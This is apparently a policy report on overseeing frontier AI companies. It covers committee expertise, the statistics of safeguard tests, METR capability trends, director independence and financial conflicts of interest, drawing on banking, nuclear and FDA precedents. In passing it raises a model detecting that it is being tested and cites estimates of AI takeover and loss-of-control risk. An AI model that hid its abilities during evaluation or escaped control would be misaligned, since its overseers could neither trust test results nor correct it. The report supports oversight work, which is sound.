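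Putting a number on each step of an argument exposes its assumptions, but multiplying the numbers can make a weak argument look precise. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the company developed all three from the same examples, a request unlike those examples might get past all of them, and the true rate could be as high as one in ten.

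An overseer should ask which assumption, if wrong, would put the risk over the limit, and who has tried to disprove it. Silicon Valley Bank's directors could have asked the same questions of the managers who changed the assumption about deposits.

### Literacy, expertise and outside advice

Every committee member should be able to ask these questions and recognise an evasive answer. Members need some background knowledge, such as how developers train a model, why it can become more capable afterwards and what a confidence limit means, but they don't need to know how to program. A member who knows this much can follow a specialist's objection, as the European guidelines expect of bank directors.

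Some members need enough expertise to raise objections that aren't in the papers they are given. OpenAI (2024) cited expertise in AI safety as its reason for appointing Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, to its board and safety committee.

A committee can hire outside experts once it knows what it wants to find out, such as a virologist to review one experiment or a security firm to attack one system. But it won't commission a check on test requests unless someone doubts them, so its own members must have the skills to notice problems. Five people could cover those skills for a model with dangerous abilities in both hacking and biology.

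| Member's field | What they check | Likely mistake without them | Advice the committee can buy in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Whether testers got the model's best performance, and whether it could detect the test | Taking a low score as proof of low ability | A repeat of an evaluation with better tools |
| Security | Which attackers the defences can stop | Taking a certificate as proof that the weights are safe | A penetration test |
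| Biology | Whether test tasks match the steps that hold back a real attacker | Confusing textbook answers with practical ability | A review by a specialist in one pathogen or technique |
| Statistics | Whether tests are independent, and what failure rate they can rule out | Taking no failures as no risk | A recalculation of a result that a member has questioned |
| Risk management or law | Whether the evidence meets the company's limits, and who must act on it | Discussing the evidence well without reaching a clear decision | An opinion on a particular legal duty |

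The members depend on each other more than a table can show. If the 300 clean tests used requests for help with a biological weapon, for example, the committee would need both the biologist and the statistician to interpret them. The biologist can check whether the requests cover the most dangerous steps, but without the statistician, the committee may conclude that the filter never fails. The statistician can explain the 1% limit, but without the biologist, nobody will notice if all 300 requests concern steps that any biology student could manage unaided.

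Recusal, when a member steps out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, harms a committee more than absence does. A member who is ill can still send questions in advance, but a recused member should have no influence on the decision, so the committee loses her questions as well as her vote. But conflicts are often known before the meeting, so the company has time to find a stand-in with the same expertise. A committee should define its quorum by discipline as well as headcount, so that it cannot decide without someone who understands the main risk.

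### How fast the knowledge dates

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

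At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If that pace held, it would grow about 1,000-fold during an overseer's three-year term. The three years of experience that satisfy the European Central Bank would be valuable in AI too, but much of it would be with systems far less capable than current ones.

Specialists also struggle to keep up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast on 14 January that the time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five for the previous leading model, and she thought her forecast looked much too conservative.

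These figures are also much less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

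Equal multiples may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that the tasks METR's chart suggested the companies' models could do were 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks they completed 80% of the time in practice.

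Overseers can rely on AI advancing quickly without relying on any particular number of hours. The rule of three and the habit of asking who tried to break a safeguard will not go out of date, but knowledge of what models can do and which tests are still informative may not last from one release to the next. Overseers therefore need a fresh briefing before each major decision, and an annual training day won't be enough.

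### How far experts agree

Recruiting experts doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed them with a partner and then revised the scores. The study compared the resulting preferences with those of researchers outside the pair.

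Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion helped only when researchers were strongly confident, raising their agreement from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement at 77%.

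They also studied why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better preparation could prevent many of these disagreements. But more reading won't necessarily settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

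Choosing a research project differs from approving a release, and ten fairly junior researchers are a small sample. They had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so some of the disagreement may reflect haste. But more time and access do not remove the difficulty. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had access to confidential evidence that few outsiders see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

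A committee should have each member write down their view and how confident they are in it, both before and after the discussion. The chair can then see whether two experts disagree because one missed something in the written material or because they expect the model to behave differently. When a decision depends heavily on one field, a second expert in that field is worth the expense.

AI advisers can't yet fill the gap. The best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them good enough to use.

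### What directors know now

Few directors of large companies have recognised expertise in AI. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7% between 2021 and 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). In Canada, 6% of directors in the TSX 60, an index of large listed companies, met researchers' criteria for AI literacy in 2026 (Kervin, *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada*, 2026). In a survey cited in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Axios, 2026), 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI.

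The surveys define expertise differently, and they mostly cover companies that use AI rather than build it. They don't measure whether a director could find flaws in a safeguard test. But they suggest that an AI company will find few suitable people if it recruits only from existing boards.

Directors' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) found that 75% of board members rated their knowledge of AI as equal to or better than their peers', while nearly 40% of chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Directors also give expertise less weight than cultural fit when they recruit. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 81% of directors rated fit with the board's culture as very important in their next recruit, and 27% said the same of specialised expertise.

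A practical exercise would be more reliable. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test of research judgement that could serve as a model. About 394 applicants to the summer 2026 programme of MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, evaluated a hypothetical research direction and received a score. Candidates for an oversight committee could spend two hours on an invented safety report with planted flaws, such as reworded test requests or an audit of the wrong network, and then write the questions they would put to managers. Examiners should mark only flaws with a clear answer, since experts often disagree about the rest. The exercise could also be used to train current members, with new flaws each year.

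### Judgement and technical skill

Many experienced directors would object that a board needs good judgement and can hire technical skill. They have a point, because how much risk to accept is not a technical question, and a committee of specialists might be bad at reaching a decision or standing up to a chief executive. Specialists can also share the assumptions of the engineers they oversee, and an outsider may be the only person willing to ask why the company needs to release the model this month. Technical knowledge also goes out of date faster than judgement.

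But overseers can't exercise judgement about a problem that nobody has noticed. A wise chair who takes "no failures in 300 tests" to mean that the system never fails has no reason to hesitate. She can hire experts, but they will sometimes disagree, and she can't choose sensibly between them without understanding what they disagree about. Relying on the company's own engineers would make her dependent on the people whose work she is supposed to check.

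The objection is a good reason not to fill a committee with specialists, and to keep a seat for someone who has stopped a popular project before, but it is a weak argument against requiring literacy, because the requirement is modest. An intelligent adult can learn the rule of three in an afternoon. Learning to recognise a bad answer from a confident engineer takes longer and probably requires some practice on reports with known flaws. A candidate who won't spend a few days on that is unlikely to read a long safety report closely before a vote.

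## Independence and double roles

A committee member who spots the flaw in a safety report still has to be willing to say so. Independence should make that more likely, but people use the word for three different things:

- Formal independence: a person has none of the ties on a set list, such as a recent job at the company.
- Independence of judgement: a person decides on the evidence, whatever management would prefer.
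- Institutional independence: management does not control who sits on a body, how long they serve, what they earn or how much the body can spend.

A company secretary can check a list of ties in an afternoon, and a lawyer can read a body's founding documents to see who appoints and pays its members. Members' judgement can be assessed only over time, from the questions they ask and how they vote.

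### One kind without the others

In 2016 the Delaware Supreme Court found reason to doubt the impartiality of a director of the games company Zynga. She and her husband co-owned a private aeroplane with the controlling shareholder, which the court thought suggested a close friendship. Stock-exchange independence checklists don't cover this kind of co-ownership, so a director can pass one and still find it very hard to vote against a friend.

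Insiders can exercise independent judgement, but they have more to lose by sticking to it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would have failed any independence checklist. Yet in November 2023 he voted with three outside directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he said he regretted it and joined the employees who wanted Altman back.

An oversight body can be institutionally independent even if its members are not personally independent. A founder could give the body a permanent endowment and the power to choose its own members, then fill it with five old friends. Management could never remove them, but would probably never want to because of their friendship with the founder.

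Even a board with all three kinds of independence can have its decision reversed. The outside OpenAI directors who voted with Sutskever to dismiss Altman held no shares, the board chose its own members, and, as Time notes, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about AI safety, so investors did not overturn a safety decision. But the board depended on employees and investors who could leave, and no appointment rule could have changed that.

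### Independence rules in other fields

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director isn't independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years or have an immediate family member who is one of its executives, and the rules limit payments and business dealings. The board must also decide that a director has no other relationship that would interfere with their judgement, so directors rule on their own colleagues. A company can opt out of the majority requirement if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. The rules don't apply to private companies.

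European banking guidelines distinguish formal independence from "independence of mind". Every director of a bank, including its executives, must have independence of mind, which includes the courage to challenge colleagues and the ability to resist groupthink. Large and listed banks also need enough directors who are formally independent. The guidelines presume that a director is not independent if they have held an executive post at the bank in the past five years or a top staff job there in the past three, or have served on the board for 12 consecutive years. A bank can still try to persuade its supervisor that such a director is independent.

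The 12-year limit exists because people who work together for years tend to become friends, or at least stop challenging each other. It would do almost nothing in AI. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so no director of either company could reach the limit before the end of 2027. Many of the people qualified to oversee a frontier company have also already worked with its founders, often at another AI company, and a limit on years of board service doesn't cover those earlier ties.

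At large American banks, the independence rule for risk committees covers only the chair, so in principle the chief executive could hold another seat. The chair can't have worked for the bank in the past three years or have one of its executives in the family, and must meet the stock exchange's definition of independence.

Under the 1976 industry standard, American nuclear operators let people with line responsibility for running the plant make up only a minority of a review committee's quorum. If the quorum is five, at most two can be plant managers, though the other three may still work for the same company. The standard limits the influence of people who would be reviewing their own decisions, but it doesn't protect the committee from pressure from the company as a whole.

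British operators rely more on their own employees for oversight. Besides the nuclear safety committee, they have internal assessors who report outside the plant's chain of command and can take a concern to the board. These assessors are not formally independent, since the operator pays their salaries, but their job is to challenge the plant's managers. They also know the plant far better than an outsider who visits four times a year.

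Drug trials have the strictest exclusions. A data monitoring committee can't include the sponsor's staff or the investigators who enrol patients in the trial. This protects the data as well as the committee's judgement. A doctor who knew the new drug was doing well might steer sicker patients towards the trial, or hesitate to enrol patients because they could end up in the control group.

| Body | Main ties that disqualify | Seats covered | Who chooses members |
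|---|---|---|---|
| Boards of US listed companies | Job at the company in the past three years; an executive in the family | A majority | Shareholders, usually from the board's own nominees |
| Boards of large or listed EU banks | Recent executive or top staff post; 12 years on the board | Enough directors, with no fixed number | Shareholders, with a supervisor's check |
| Risk committees of large US banks | Job at the bank in the past three years; an executive in the family | The chair | The board |
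| US nuclear review committees | Line responsibility for the plant | Most of the quorum | The operator |
| UK nuclear safety committees | Involvement in the operator's operations | At least one | The operator |
| Data monitoring committees | Job with the sponsor; role as an investigator in the trial | All voting members | The sponsor |

None of these rules provides much institutional independence. Drug sponsors and nuclear operators pick their own committees, and a sponsor also pays its committee's members. This is tolerable in those industries because a licensing authority provides a further check. An AI company that copied only the list of banned ties would lack that check, which is the stronger protection.

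### Two employers

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He remained a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. According to the foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

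One reason to stop him evaluating other companies' models is that a damning result for Anthropic, for example, could help OpenAI, which is 26% owned by the foundation. A federal criminal law also bars government employees from taking part in matters that would affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director.

Because of this recusal, the government cannot ask Christiano whether a particular model is dangerous, the question on which his advice would matter most. He is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, and evaluating frontier models was a large part of his work at CAISI. The government can still ask him about standards or safeguards in general.

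Recusal also can't remove knowledge a person already has. Christiano may have seen confidential results about OpenAI's competitors in his government work, and he will now learn OpenAI's secrets while he advises the government. The announcement mentions no matching recusal at OpenAI, where the safety committee might have to discuss how much to tell CAISI. He should probably recuse himself from that discussion too.

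Christiano dealt with a similar conflict in April 2024 by resigning from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where he was one of the first five trustees. He left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Both resignations are easy to defend. The head of AI safety at a government institute could hardly recuse himself from work involving one of the country's leading AI companies. RAND advises governments on policies that affect Anthropic, and Matheny couldn't easily stay out of a major part of his own organisation's work. Recusing themselves at the trust instead would have left them little to do, because its main task was to choose company directors. But within five months the trust lost its alignment researcher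 and a former head of an intelligence research agency. The three remaining trustees had all come from charities, and by the end of May 2024 the trust had filled neither vacancy.

Counting recent decisions would help to choose between recusal and resignation. Before an appointment, each organisation could list its important decisions of the past year and mark those the candidate would have had to miss. Recusal is reasonable if the candidate would have missed two out of 20, but they should give up one of the jobs if they would have missed 12, or the two that mattered most. Both organisations should do this, because the one making the appointment has little reason to care what the other loses.

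### Directors on both sides

Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. The foundation can appoint and remove every company director, so these people are responsible for judging their own performance. They also owe loyalty to both a foundation with a charitable purpose and a company whose investors expect a return. This is a conflict of duty, because the two organisations' interests can diverge. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

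One argument for sharing directors is that someone who sits on both boards hears about a new model early and doesn't depend on a summary the company has written for its parent. A completely separate foundation board might be independent but know very little.

OpenAI has partly avoided this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano both sit only on the foundation's board, but Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. An observer hears the discussion but generally does not take on a director's duties to the company. This gives an overseer most of the benefit of a second seat, and other companies could easily copy it.

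OpenAI's foundation has its own interest in profit, even if its directors have no seat at the company and own no shares in it. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation would lose $26 billion on its 26% stake, money it could have spent on, say, medical research. A conscientious foundation director might worry about that loss.

### Strong opinions

When Christiano joined the foundation's board, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Two months later he said on a podcast that the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also argued that AI companies should stop improving their training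 algorithms until they had better security (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen.

By the standards of drug trials, somebody with these views might not be able to judge a release fairly. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA warns that people known for strong views on the treatments in a trial may have an "intellectual" conflict of interest and may not be the best choice for the trial's monitoring committee.

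Medical trials can have neutral overseers because doctors consider a trial ethical only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and a sponsor can usually find a cardiologist who shares that uncertainty. AI risk has no comparable neutral position. A director who puts the risk at 0.1% also has a strong opinion, though management is less likely to object to it.

A little probability shows when these opinions matter. Bayes' rule says how much a test result should change somebody's view:

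odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose one committee member starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, another starts with 1%, and both would refuse to release it above 5%. The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more probable that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. A strong test has a likelihood ratio of 10 for a bad result and 1/10 for a good one. A weak test has ratios of 2 and 1/2.

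| Test result | Member who started at 10% | Member who started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong test, bad result | 53%, refuse | 9%, refuse |
| Strong test, good result | 1.1%, approve | 0.1%, approve |
| Weak test, bad result | 18%, refuse | 2%, approve |
| Weak test, good result | 5.3%, refuse | 0.5%, approve |

Two committee members, one relaxed about AI risk and one pessimistic, will agree after a strong safety test but disagree after a weak one, whatever the test finds. When the test is weak, whoever picked the committee has in effect decided the vote. Many AI safety tests are weak, so a company that appoints only people who are relaxed about AI risk can be fairly sure of approval before anybody runs a test. A committee of pessimists would be just as predictable in refusing it.

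American courts hold regulators to a stricter standard of impartiality when they judge a particular case than when they write rules. In 1979 a federal appeals court let the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Michael Pertschuk, take part in writing rules on advertising to children, although he had publicly criticised such advertising. The court held that an official should step aside from rule-making only if there is clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". In 1970 the same court had overturned a commission ruling against a chain of finishing schools because an earlier chairman had appeared to prejudge the case in a speech.

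The distinction between holding a general opinion and prejudging a specific case suits AI oversight. Christiano's call for companies to stop work on algorithms is a general opinion, and OpenAI knew before it appointed him that he thought the industry's safeguards were inadequate. If he announced, before reading the test results, that he would block a particular model, he should not vote on it. The same should apply to a director who promised investors that the model would be out by March.

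His changing estimates are some evidence of an open mind. Constantin reports that he pointed, among other things, to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. In September he had cautioned that his figures were rough expressions of belief, so the rise from 4% to about 10% shouldn't be given much weight. It would be more useful for every member to write down, before seeing the evidence on a model, which results would lead them to approve or refuse it, because a member who can't name any result that would change their vote has nothing to contribute to the review.

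### Duties to the company

Company lawyers have a more basic objection, which is that independence rules cut a director's ties to management but not the director's duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Even a perfectly independent director of an ordinary company who wants to delay a model has to believe that the delay is good for the company, at least in the long run. That is easy to believe if an accident would bankrupt the company, but much harder if most of the harm would fall on strangers who could never prove which model caused it.

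The conflict is weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are public benefit corporations. But their directors have wide discretion over how to balance profit against the public purpose, and only shareholders can sue over it. The trustees of Anthropic's trust are in much the same position, although their own money isn't at stake. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission.

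In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Under such a rule, directors don't have to justify a safety decision on commercial grounds. Data monitoring committees have a comparable duty, since their first responsibility is to the patients in the clinical trial.

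Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter see a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between investors and directors with this kind of freedom, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians," according to Governance Intelligence. Fortune (2026) describes their main precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling there, and the independent directors sued Unilever.

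The guardians in that case had strong institutional independence and achieved roughly the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter make a good argument that overseers should not have a mission as broad as the benefit of humanity, because nobody can tell when they have exceeded it. The argument is weaker against a committee whose only power is to stop a model that exceeds a written risk limit. Investors can read the limit before they buy shares, and a court could tell whether the committee had applied it.

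### Meta's Oversight Board

The technology industry's most ambitious attempt at institutional independence is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on whether particular posts should stay on its platforms. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), by Board member Suzanne Nossel, draws on her experience there to assess what effective oversight of frontier AI companies would require.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, is an example of a promise without a binding mechanism. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls it a document about "vibes, not rights". Her fellow board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, summarise her criticism that it has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users.

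Yoshino and Lemos would instead want an oversight body that makes some decisions that bind the company, has funding the company can't take back, and controls its own membership. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body should also publish its reasons. All three writers have a stake in the Oversight Board's reputation, but these protections are sensible and most are easy to verify.

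Anthropic's trust has some safeguards for independence. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no shares, are paid only for their time and service, and choose new trustees "in consultation with the company". But Yoshino and Lemos object that trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement Anthropic hasn't published, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The short terms would be worse if management decided on renewals, but even without that, a trustee who has just blocked a popular decision should not have to seek reappointment within months.

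An overseer can remain dependent on its funder even when the funding is irrevocable. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It could not take back the first payment, but it could have declined to make the second. A body that will need more money in three years has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever might provide it. An endowment large enough to fund the body permanently would avoid this.

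Meta's Oversight Board has a respectable record. It has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts should stay up and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) considers that promise empty but accepts that the board has achieved "meaningful independence" and brought about real reforms.

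In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure. The board could overrule Meta on individual posts, but it had no power to stop the rule changes. An AI committee that can block a release but has no say over the company's safety policy would be in the same position, because managers who expected a refusal could change the policy first.

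## Financial conflicts of interest

An overseer with a secure seat and a fixed term can still stand to gain or lose a lot of money from a decision. Financial ties are easier to trace than friendships, so regulators have written more detailed rules about them, and researchers can compare how people with and without such ties vote. Most of the researchers' evidence comes from drug regulation.

### How money reaches an overseer

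| Tie | How it could sway a decision about an AI model | Why it is hard to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options in the company | A delay may reduce the value of the holding | Shares in a private company are difficult to sell |
| Director's fees | An overseer who refuses a release may lose the seat and the income | Somebody has to pay overseers |
| Consulting | The company can offer more work or stop offering it | A contract that comes after the decision appears on no form |
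| Research grants | A laboratory may need the company to renew its funding | The money goes to a university, so the professor can say it isn't personal |
| Holdings in a rival or supplier | A rival may gain if the model is late, and a chip-maker if training goes ahead | Ordinary investment funds hold both |
| Donations from investors to the overseer's employer | The employer could lose a donor | The overseer may not know who gave what |

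Most of these ties favour approval, but a large holding in a rival gives an overseer a reason to find fault.

Options create a worse conflict of interest than shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If a director can buy at $100 and the share rises to $120, she makes $20. If the share falls, she makes nothing, whether it ends at $95 or at zero, while a shareholder loses more the further it falls.

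Index funds, which spread money across a whole stock market, usually pose little conflict of interest for people in sensitive jobs. But if Nvidia makes up 7% of an index, someone with $1 million in the fund has $70,000 invested in the company that sells the chips for many large training runs. Banning index funds would rule out almost anyone with a pension, so it is sensible to allow broad funds and treat a technology fund as a holding in the companies it owns.

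### From disclosure to exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. The overseer declares her financial tie and takes part as usual, and everyone else has to guess how far to discount her opinion. A waiver is a little stricter, because someone else must decide that she may take part despite the conflict. That person often wants her expertise, and so has a reason to grant the waiver.

When an overseer recuses herself, the decision loses her expertise. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) cites an example from 2005, when an FDA committee met to consider whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, was dangerous to the heart. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Within weeks, an outside reanalysis of the trial data found that patients taking it had about twice the rate of deaths, heart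 attacks and strokes, and its makers later abandoned it.

A cooling-off period bars someone from an oversight role for a year or more after their tie to a company ends, or from taking the company's money for a time after they leave the role. Without a ban on later payments, a company can reward a helpful overseer with a job after their term. Even under a two-year ban, the overseer can look forward to a job when the ban ends.

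An overseer who is divesting from an AI company should sell the shares before seeing any confidential test results, since a later sale could count as insider trading. Shareholders in private AI companies often need the company's permission to sell. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner, does not remove the conflict of interest until the trustee has sold the shares, because the owner knows which shares went into it.

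The strictest remedy is to exclude anyone with a financial conflict. The EU's food safety agency (EFSA) applies "unconditional restrictions" to experts who work for the food industry or hold investments in it, according to its *Trusted science*. A flat ban is simple to apply, but it excludes people whose judgement a small holding would not affect, and some fields may have few experts without ties. A compromise is to exclude people by default but let them argue for an exception. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) describes such a rule at the Association of American Medical Colleges, which prohibited financial ties between a trial's lead researcher and its sponsor unless the benefits of the research outweighed the risks.

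### The rules for drug experts

FDA advisory committees are panels of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. Their members count as temporary government employees, so 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for them to take part in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. The law also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an employer and any prospective employer with whom they are negotiating. The same law keeps Christiano, as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, out of government matters that affect the foundation's finances. Regulations exempt diversified funds and small shareholdings, with a long-standing limit of $15,000 in listed shares when the matter concerns a specific company.

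The FDA can waive the ban if the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The second ground lets the agency keep an expert with serious conflicts if it needs her enough, so the FDA's 2008 guidance adds a ceiling. A member whose disqualifying interests total more than $50,000 should generally not take part, however useful she would be. At the time of Lurie's study, exclusion was automatic only when investments exceeded $100,000, or 15% of a member's net worth.

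Congress limited the number of these waivers in 2007 and dropped the limit in 2012. The FDA still has to publish each waiver before the meeting. In April 2025 it said it would stop drug company employees from serving as official committee members wherever the law allowed.

These rules mostly don't cover donations to a member's organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies, and at 11% the company whose drug was under review had funded the group. Draft FDA guidance from 2016, which the agency has never finalised, treats such a link to the company under review as an "appearance issue" rather than a conflict that requires recusal. Members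 need a separate waiver for appearance issues. The FDA issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published one. The relevant section of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form, and its instructions don't mention organisations.

Data monitoring committees have much looser rules, although their members see a trial's results long before an advisory committee does. Section 208 doesn't apply to these members because they work for the sponsor. The FDA's 2006 guidance recommends that sponsors screen candidates, exclude anyone with a serious conflict and tell the whole committee about lesser ones, including any seat on a committee for a competing product. The 2024 draft guidance still leaves this screening to the sponsor. A company decides which of its own payments create a serious conflict, much as an AI company does when it appoints its safety committee.

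### The Vioxx trial

In 1999 the drug company Merck was running VIGOR, a trial that compared its new painkiller, Vioxx, with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. By November, 79 of the roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or suffered serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The data monitoring committee discussed the gap and decided in December to let the trial continue. It also asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart problems.

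In 2006 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the committee's chair, an academic rheumatologist, and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. He had also signed a contract to consult for Merck for 12 days at $5,000 a day. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (*BMJ*, 2007), Krumholz and colleagues, who had worked on lawsuits against Merck, gave much the same account and dated the contract to about two weeks before the trial ended in early 2000.

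The committee had a respectable reason to continue. The gap of 79 to 41 was almost certainly real, since one that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials if the two drugs were equally safe for the heart. But naproxen might have been protecting the heart, as aspirin does, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. Merck had set up the trial to compare stomach bleeds, and Vioxx was causing far fewer of them. A chair with no Merck shares might well have voted the same way. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

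The money may have had no effect, but nobody can now be sure of that, and a simple rule would have avoided the doubt. The shares alone would exceed today's $50,000 ceiling for an FDA advisory committee. The contract would have been harder to prevent. It came after the December vote, so no disclosure form completed at his appointment could have listed it, and only a ban on later payments would have covered it.

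### Whether ties change votes

In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted on whether Vioxx and two similar drugs should be available to patients. Ten of its 32 voting members had consulted for the drugs' makers. According to figures that Lurie and colleagues quote, 93% of these consultants' votes favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of votes from members without such ties. The committee supported the return of Vioxx by 17 votes to 15. Without the ten consultants' votes, it would have rejected Vioxx by 14 to 8 and also opposed one of the other two drugs.

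A study by Lurie and colleagues, from the consumer group Public Citizen, examined the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but members stepped aside completely in only about 1% of cases. The researchers could analyse a vote on a specific drug at 76 meetings, and excluding everyone with a tie did not change the result at any of them.

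Excluding every member with a financial tie made the voting margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Most of this shift could have occurred without bias, because removing voters can shrink a margin even if they vote in the same proportion as everyone else. For example, if a committee votes 9–3 for a drug and the four members with ties split 3–1, excluding them leaves a vote of 6–2 and reduces the margin from six to four.

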